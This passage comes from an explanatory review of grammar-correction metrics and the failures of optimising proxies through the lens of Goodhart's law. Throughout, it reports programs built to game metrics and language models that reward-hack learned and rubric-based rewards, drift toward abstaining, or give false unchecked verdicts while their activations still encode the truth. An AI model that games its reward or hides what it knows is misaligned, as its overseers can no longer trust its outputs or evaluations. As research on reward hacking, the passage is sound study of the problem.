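An output designed for one metric often fails on another. "The weather is mild." scores 0 on IMPARA and loses a point on Scribendi for every input. Goto and colleagues therefore ranked all the systems and programs on each metric and averaged the ranks, so a lower number is better. They did this once with SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA, and once with nine measures that also included three language models, each judging both sentences and edits:

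| System or program | Average rank, three metrics | Average rank, nine measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5-11B | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Majority vote | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| GECToR-2024 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| Program for IMPARA | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| Program for Scribendi | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| Program for SOME | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| Program for model judges | 13.3 | 6.0 |

Averaging three metrics lowered most of the programs' rankings, but not enough to put them all below the real systems. The program for IMPARA still came fifth of 14, partly because it also beat every real system on SOME. The program that always returns "The weather is mild." tied with the majority vote, and both finished ahead of GECToR-2024.

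When nine metrics were averaged, the programs designed for SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA took the last three places. But the program designed for model judges came sixth, because six of the nine metrics were model judges. Averaging protects against gaming only if the metrics have different weaknesses.

Converting scores to ranks also hides how badly a program fails. The program for IMPARA scored −3,957 on Scribendi, but it was penalized no more than if it had scored just below the worst real system. A stricter rule would require a minimum score on every metric. If the minimums for SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA were each set at the lowest score of any real system, all four programs would fail. A program designed to satisfy several metrics at once might still pass, but Goto and colleagues didn't try to build one.

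### Repairing the edit-based score

Other researchers have kept the edits and tried to score them more fairly. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEME2.0*, divide the result into four scores. Three of them are shares of the places where the reference changes the source:

- Hit-correction is the share that the system corrected as the annotator did.
- Wrong-correction is the share that it changed in some other way.
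- Under-correction is the share that it left alone.
- Over-correction is the share of the system's own edits made where the reference changes nothing.

The overall score for a whole test set is:

> 0.45 × hit + 0.35 × (1 − wrong) + 0.15 × (1 − under) + 0.05 × (1 − over)

These weights make a system much less cautious than F0.5 does. Turning a missed error into a hit raises the score by 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and turning it into a wrong correction lowers the score by 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, with both amounts divided by the number of places to correct. Ignoring the small over-correction term, an attempt raises the expected score if its chance of matching is above 25%. Under F0.5, the threshold is 56% for a system that scores 0.70.

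Suppose the reference changes 100 places, and a system gets 50 right, 10 wrong and misses 40, while making 20 edits elsewhere. Its developer can either remove those 20 edits or correct 10 of the missed errors:

| Version | CLEME2.0 | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.668 | 0.595 |
| Without the 20 extra edits | 0.680 | 0.735 |
| With 10 more errors corrected | 0.729 | 0.652 |

F0.5 favours removing extra edits, and CLEME2.0 favours correcting more errors. CLEME2.0's low weight on over-correction suits fluent rewriting, but it also means that a needless change of meaning lowers the score only slightly where the reference has no edit.

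CLEME2.0 can catch some half-finished corrections because it groups neighbouring changes. In one example, a system changes "diagonosed out" to "diagnosed out", but the reference has only "diagnosed". CLEME2.0 counts this as one wrong correction. A scorer that treated the spelling and the extra word separately would give credit for the spelling. CLEME2.0 has no such check for edits that are far apart.

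It is unclear whether CLEME2.0 handles full rewrites well. Ryu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.598 with people's whole-sentence judgments when they included the two fluent versions. In *JELV*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found −0.665 on the part of SEEDA about social media and −0.656 on the other part, so the difference in test data is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two studies.

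### Checking edits that the reference lacks

JELV addresses good edits that no reference contains. Zhan and colleagues collected 2,797 pairs of sentences that differ in a single edit, with labels for whether the edit is valid, meaning that it is grammatical, preserves the meaning and improves fluency. Three language models working in sequence matched the human labels 91% of the time. A smaller classifier trained on the models' outputs was right 79% of the time. The metric uses this classifier to reclassify some false positives as true positives.

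The classifier evaluates each edit with the rest of the sentence already corrected to match the reference. This isolates the edit but hides the system's other unmatched edits, so two edits that are valid on their own but clash when combined could both pass.

The full metric adds a fluency score for the whole sentence, again from GPT-2:

> score = (1 − γ) × edit score + γ × fluency score

Zhan and colleagues chose γ to give the best agreement with people. When the human scores included the fluent versions, the best value was 1.00 in both parts of SEEDA. At that value the edit score has no effect, and the metric is just GPT-2's estimate of how predictable the output is. That estimate reached a correlation of 0.974 with people's edit judgments, although it uses neither the source nor a reference. A program that returned the same very predictable sentence for every input would presumably score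 well too.

UOT-ERRANT, the metric from Goto and colleagues that gives partial credit for similar edits, accounts for some connections between edits. It measures each edit's effect by removing that edit from the finished correction, so the result depends on the other edits in the sentence. When Goto and colleagues instead applied each edit alone to the source sentence, the metric's correlation with human judgments fell from 0.705 to 0.430 on a set that included the fluent versions.

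UOT-ERRANT still relies heavily on the references. Its correlation was 0.705 with two fluent references by non-experts, but 0.445 with a single fluent reference by an expert. SOME reached 0.965 on the same systems without any references. UOT-ERRANT is also poorly suited to punctuation, because a comma changes a sentence's representation very little.

### Learning from preferences between corrections

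Ryu and colleagues developed SURE, a metric that estimates how good a correction is from the source and the correction together. Its training data includes both minimal corrections and free rewrites. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 compared 8,093 pairs of corrections and all agreed on 4,846. Ryu and colleagues trained SURE on 2,400 of those pairs. SURE also learned to score grammaticality, faithfulness to the source and fluency separately, and to detect whether a correction had fixed each known error.

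SURE matched people's edit-based preferences in 73.3% of comparisons between a rewriting system and a traditional one, compared with 67.1% for SOME. Between two traditional systems, SURE matched them only 60.4% of the time.

Ryu and colleagues trained versions of the metric with and without the rewrites in the training data. Including them raised agreement by about 2 points on comparisons between rewriting and traditional systems. On comparisons between pairs of traditional systems, it lowered agreement by 2.3 points for edit judgments and 3.7 points for whole-sentence judgments. Across all edit judgments of individual sentences, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.1%. A metric that is better at recognising good rewrites may therefore be slightly worse at comparing small repairs.

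SURE protects meaning less well than its design suggests. In the 2,400 training pairs, the preferred correction was also the more grammatical one in 2,367 cases and the more fluent one in 2,179, but the more faithful one in only 1,264, or 53%. The pairs therefore provided little signal for training SURE's overall score to reward faithfulness. Its separate faithfulness score is nearly independent of its fluency score, which makes it useful for diagnosis. But on another dataset of human ratings, it ranked the correction that better preserved the meaning higher in only 53.8% of pairs. SOME did so in 84.1%, though it had the advantage of being trained on that dataset.

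### Which scores have faced optimisation?

A score can work well for ranking finished systems but fail when developers use it to choose or train them. Most of these scores have had only the first kind of test:

| Score | Covers the whole output? | Protection of meaning | Test as a target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLEU | Sequences of up to four words | Overlap with the reference | Choosing a minimum number of votes |
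| SOME | Yes | Rating with a weight of 0.02 | Deliberate gaming, which succeeded |
| Scribendi | Yes | Surface similarity | Deliberate gaming, which succeeded |
| IMPARA | Yes | Similarity of representations | Deliberate gaming, which succeeded |
| Model judges | Yes, if they receive sentences | Depends on the prompt | Deliberate gaming, which mostly succeeded |
| CLEME2.0 | No, only groups of nearby changes | Small penalty for extra edits | None |
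| JELV | Only through its fluency score | Check on each unmatched edit | Selecting training data |
| UOT-ERRANT | Partly, through each edit's effect | Similarity to the reference's edits | None |
| SURE | Yes | Learned from preferences | None |

JELV comes closest to a practical test. Zhan and colleagues had four language models write extra references for 38,692 sentences and used JELV's classifier to discard invalid ones. They then retrained eight systems on the filtered set, which raised M2 scores by 0.15 to 0.47 points and scores on JELV's own metric by 0.5 to 1.9 points compared with the original data. The larger gains on JELV's metric could be real improvements that M2 can't detect, or the systems may have learned to produce the kind of edit that the classifier accepts. The study doesn't include human ratings, which would distinguish these explanations.

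Goto and colleagues mention UOT-ERRANT as a possible reward for reinforcement learning, and note that the computation it needs could be a problem. Ryu and colleagues call SURE a reward model but didn't train a correction system with it.

By contrast, developers train systems with rewards modelled on F0.5. *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) gives a model 6 points for leaving a correct sentence alone but only 2 for properly correcting a faulty one. It deducts 0.05 points for missing an error and 0.1 for changing a correct sentence. Under these rewards, even a model that could fix any error perfectly should edit a sentence only if the sentence is more than about 75% likely to contain an error. The researchers also tried 4 points for leaving a correct sentence alone, which would lower the threshold to 67%, but chose 6 because it gave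 a higher F0.5.

Another possible target is the amount of work left for a human editor. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Johnson and colleagues (2025) had eight professional editors correct learner sentences and the output of two GEC systems, and recorded how long each correction took. They used these times to build PEET, a scorer that estimates how long an output would take to finish. An irrelevant sentence such as "The weather is mild." would need complete rewriting, so a measure of editing time should penalise it heavily. But the editors had instructions to make minimal edits and avoid rewriting, so PEET estimates the time needed to make a sentence correct, which may be much less than it would take to make it natural.

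## What does this case suggest about optimising a narrow proxy?

F0.5 and the fluency scores are proxies for how well a sentence has been corrected. Goodhart's law is the usual name for what goes wrong when people optimise a proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later.

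*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can fail, and the grammar case fits some of them much better than others.

### Which variants fit?

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so whatever scores highest probably has a lucky error as well as a high true value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. F0.5 is noisy because a match depends partly on which of several good wordings the annotator happened to choose. A developer who tries many settings and keeps the highest-scoring one should therefore expect a lower score on new text.

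Noise alone doesn't explain why sentences get worse, though. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out the case where the true value and the measurement error are independent and normally distributed. The expected true value then keeps rising with the measured score, but more slowly. If the true value and the error have equal variance, the expected true value rises half as much as the score.

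Extremal Goodhart occurs when pursuing a high score leads to conditions where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. This case seems to fit at first. Kobayashi and colleagues found that M2's rank correlation with people's whole-sentence judgments was 0.71 for the systems of 2014 but 0.49 for SEEDA's conventional neural systems, while ERRANT's fell from 0.70 to 0.41. Including SEEDA's two fluent versions left little agreement.

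Fluent rewrites get a low F0.5, so a developer who tunes a system to raise that score will make it produce fewer of them. The measure failed on these rewrites because language models introduced a new kind of correction, and this happened without anyone optimising F0.5 to an extreme. The programs that exploited the fluency metrics are a purer example of optimisation making a proxy fail, since they found useless sentences that scored higher than any real correction.

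In causal Goodhart, somebody raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who changes the test scores. This variant fits the tuning best. A better command of English raises both a system's F0.5 and the quality of its sentences, but stricter confidence settings raised GECToR's F0.5 without changing what the network had learned. The fit is only partial, because stricter settings also remove bad edits, as readers want.

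Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with goals of its own, so it seems a poor fit for this case. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly apocryphal example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Developers in a competition ranked by F0.5 also have an incentive to raise their scores, but the organisers said they wanted caution, and the correction systems had no goals of their own.

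El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that the strong form depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. The majority vote of seven systems scored well above its average member on F0.5 and just below it on GLEU. That is a slight loss at most, and without human ratings it isn't clear that readers would notice it.

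### Over-optimising a learned reward

Researchers have measured the harmful form more carefully in language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Measuring the effect of too much of this training would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. The smaller models served as proxies, and the gold model's score counted as the truth.

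They optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method moved from the starting model by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. With d as its square root, the gain R in gold score followed these curves:

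> best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

> reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α controls the early gain and β the later loss. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β), and the gain has disappeared by d = α / β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. A larger language model didn't over-optimise noticeably more. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimised answers drift away from the kind the proxy was trained on.

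An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is wrong by the same constant for every answer still ranks the answers perfectly. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

The pattern also appeared with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had both the training judge and a stronger judge grade its answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Randomly leaving out some criteria at each step reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

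A proxy can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria omit something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these problems. A stronger training judge greatly reduced the first. Even so, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. F0.5 mostly has the second problem, because ERRANT usually counts matches correctly but the count doesn't measure naturalness.

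An overall quality score can also hide damage. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot training in which the success rate rose, but the robot also handled the wrong object more often. A grammar system's average score could similarly improve while the system produced more half-finished corrections.

### A learned judge and a fixed counting rule

The grammar case differs from Gao and colleagues' experiment in more than its subject:

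| | Learned reward model | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of the score | A network's prediction of preferences | A count of matches with human edits |
| Main weakness | Wrong predictions on unfamiliar answers | No credit for good edits outside the references |
| Can it score new text? | Yes | Only with a reference |
| Usual optimisation | Thousands of answers or long training | A few cut-offs, or weights in an ensemble |

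The need for a reference limits how far anyone can exploit F0.5. A program can search for an answer that a reward model overrates, even for a new prompt, but it can't search for a sentence with a high F0.5 unless someone has already corrected the source. A developer can therefore tune only general behaviour, such as how confident the system must be before it makes an edit.

However, a fixed rule isn't safe in itself. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal terms and words. On 320 yes-or-no questions, the model's accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072, mainly because it stopped giving an answer in the required form. The reward encouraged responses longer than the length limit allowed, so the model often ran out of space before reaching the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk couldn't determine whether it had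 also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

Grammar researchers have begun to train this way too. *VAA-CSEC* (2026), which describes a Chinese correction system, uses F0.5 as the core of its reward and adds a penalty for over-correction. This optimises the score much more strongly than choosing a cut-off does. No published study seems to have tracked human ratings of naturalness during such training, which could show whether they follow a curve like the one Gao and colleagues found.

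### A sum over parts is blind to how the parts fit

F0.5 gives partial credit for "at the night" because it has no term for whether edits work together. Medical rubrics usually have the same weakness, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested by changing only how the reward combined the criteria.

Training on a weighted sum of rubric criteria raised a model's coverage of the rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, that test whether the answer gets the important decision right. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The researchers then grouped the original criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. This recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost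 none.

A summed score credits each criterion independently, while an all-or-nothing group gives credit only if all its criteria are met. If theKEY correction were "in the night" to "at night", an all-or-nothing score would give no credit for changing "in" to "at" unless the system also deleted "the".

The medical model gave too much advice because its score barely penalised additions, which made them an easy way to gain points. F0.5 has the same blind spot, but it leads grammar systems to correct too little. Each unmatched edit lowers the score, so the easy way to raise it is to keep only the safest edits.

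Sums aren't always harmful. In the experiment's creative writing tasks, two model judges preferred the untrained model in under 2% of comparisons. Grouping also has a drawback, since somebody has to decide which parts belong together. If a grammar score treated the whole sentence as one group, nearly every good correction would score zero, because a sentence can have over a thousand valid corrections. Most edits are independent, so a better score would group only those that depend on each other.

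### A heavy penalty on wrong action rewards inaction

Suppose a system gains 1 point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets 0 for not answering. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). F0.5 works in a similar way, but its implied λ depends on the system's current score F. One more matching edit raises F0.5 in proportion to 1.25 − F, and one more unmatched edit lowers it in proportion to F. So λ is F / (1.25 − F):

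| Current F0.5 | Implied penalty λ | Minimum chance of matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.37 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 0.70 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.81 | 1.84 | 65% |

The penalty for an unmatched edit, relative to the reward for a match, more than quadrupled between the CoNLL-2014 winner and the best recent ensembles, although nobody decided that wrong corrections had become that much more harmful.

Withholding edits that fall below the threshold makes sense if wrong edits do real damage, but many edits that F0.5 counts as wrong are harmless. Training may also make a model more cautious than even the reward justifies.

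*Abstention as an Action* (2026) explains how a model can drift towards answering nothing. If it starts out answering nearly everything and loses points overall, training pushes it to answer less. As answers become rare, the signal that could teach it which questions to answer fades, and so does the pull back towards the starting model. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse early in training with rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

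Rewarding evidence-backed answers generously at first, and less later, may help. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on logic problems in which one verdict earned a fixed reward without any check, while the opposite verdict earned a reward only if the model backed it with valid evidence. They measured how often models gave the checked verdict on problems where it was right. When its reward was slightly unfavourable from the start, the rate fell to between 4% and 15%. When the reward started generous and was cut later, the rate was still at least 67%.

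For grammar correction, this case suggests teaching a system to fix as much as it can before making it cautious. GECToR does roughly this by applying its cut-offs after training. Putting the penalty into reinforcement learning is riskier, although Tian and colleagues' Chinese model shows that it needn't reduce recall much.

### A measure needs checking on the outputs it selects

Researchers usually validate a metric on existing outputs. Once developers optimise the metric, it needs to be accurate on the optimised system's outputs, which may look quite different. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this point about reward models, whose accuracy on a general benchmark can be misleading because training applies them only to the current model's answers.

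Evidence from language model training shows that a metric can be reliable for one use but not for another. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the training prompts was much more predictive of which reward model would train the better language model than accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that its scores are a good guide for best-of-n sampling but insufficient for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning.

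In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that automatic rankings may favour systems that use automatic scores to choose among their own outputs. The WMT25 competition therefore bases its official ranking on human evaluation. Grammar competitions could also use human evaluation to rank their leading entries, especially ensembles tuned to F0.5.

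One human evaluation isn't enough if developers keep tuning the system, because each round of tuning can produce new kinds of output. A small evaluation after each major change would probably be more useful than a large one on old systems.

### Did the systems and the metrics shape each other?

Östling and colleagues suspect that cautious systems and the metrics used to judge them reinforced each other. If so, replacing one badly chosen metric would not be enough to solve the problem. New metrics validated on cautious output would be untested on bold rewriting, so they would have the same gaps as the old systems.

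The SOME metric's developers tuned its weights to match human ratings of existing systems, and preservation of meaning received only 2%. Östling and colleagues argue that cautious systems rarely change the meaning, so meaning rarely affected the ratings. The resulting metric gives a very good score to changing "He is going school" into "He He He He He".

However, the systems may have been cautious more because programs were bad at rewriting before large language models than because of the metrics. Annotators were also told to make minimal edits, which would have produced cautious systems under almost any score that uses references.

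Ryu and colleagues tested part of the hypothesis by training their metric with and without free rewrites. Including rewrites raised its correlation with people's whole-sentence rankings from 0.962 to 0.989 when the test contained fluent versions, and from 0.922 to 0.945 on conventional systems, so the benefit wasn't specific to rewriting. If the training data had caused a large blind spot, the two gains would probably differ more.

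A more direct test would be to refit SOME's weights on ratings that include free rewrites, some of which change the meaning. If the hypothesis is right, meaning should get much more weight. To test the other half of the hypothesis, researchers could train three groups of otherwise identical models, one each against F1, F0.5 and a fluency score, then fit a new metric to human ratings of each group's outputs. Each new metric should do worst on the kinds of correction its group rarely produced. The competitions' switch from F1 in 2013 to F0.5 in 2014 resembles a natural experiment, but the entrants and test data changed too.

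### Where the analogy breaks down

Grammar correction starts from a source sentence, so an edit-based system that becomes too cautious returns something close to what the learner wrote. This roughly limits the damage. Gao and colleagues' curves show no such limit, and with enough optimisation the gold score falls below its starting value.

The harm is also mild and easy to reverse. Readers can notice an awkward sentence, and a developer can restore many of the missing corrections by lowering a cut-off. By contrast, Sahoo and Shenk's legal model lost most of its usefulness, and restoring that usefulness would require retraining or an earlier copy of the model.

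The preference for precision was also deliberate, and the CoNLL-2014 organisers explained it. Some of what looks like proxy failure is therefore a disagreement about what users want. The stronger examples are effects nobody intended, such as credit for half a correction or a penalty for good wording the annotator didn't think of.

None of these systems was deceptive. A tagger that discards an edit at 52% confidence isn't hiding its ability to make that edit. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment comes closer to deception. One of their models learned to give the unchecked verdict even where it was false, yet a simple classifier could still recover the true answer from the model's internal activity.

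*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that over-optimisation may lead to wider misalignment, in which a model also behaves harmfully outside the task where it learned to exploit a reward. The grammar case provides no evidence that this happens. The severe failures that worry AI safety researchers involve systems that can act in many ways, understand how people evaluate them and conceal what they are doing. A grammar corrector can do little of this. Even Gao and colleagues, who studied much more flexible models, warn that their curves may no longer hold once systems are capable enough to manipulate the proxy.
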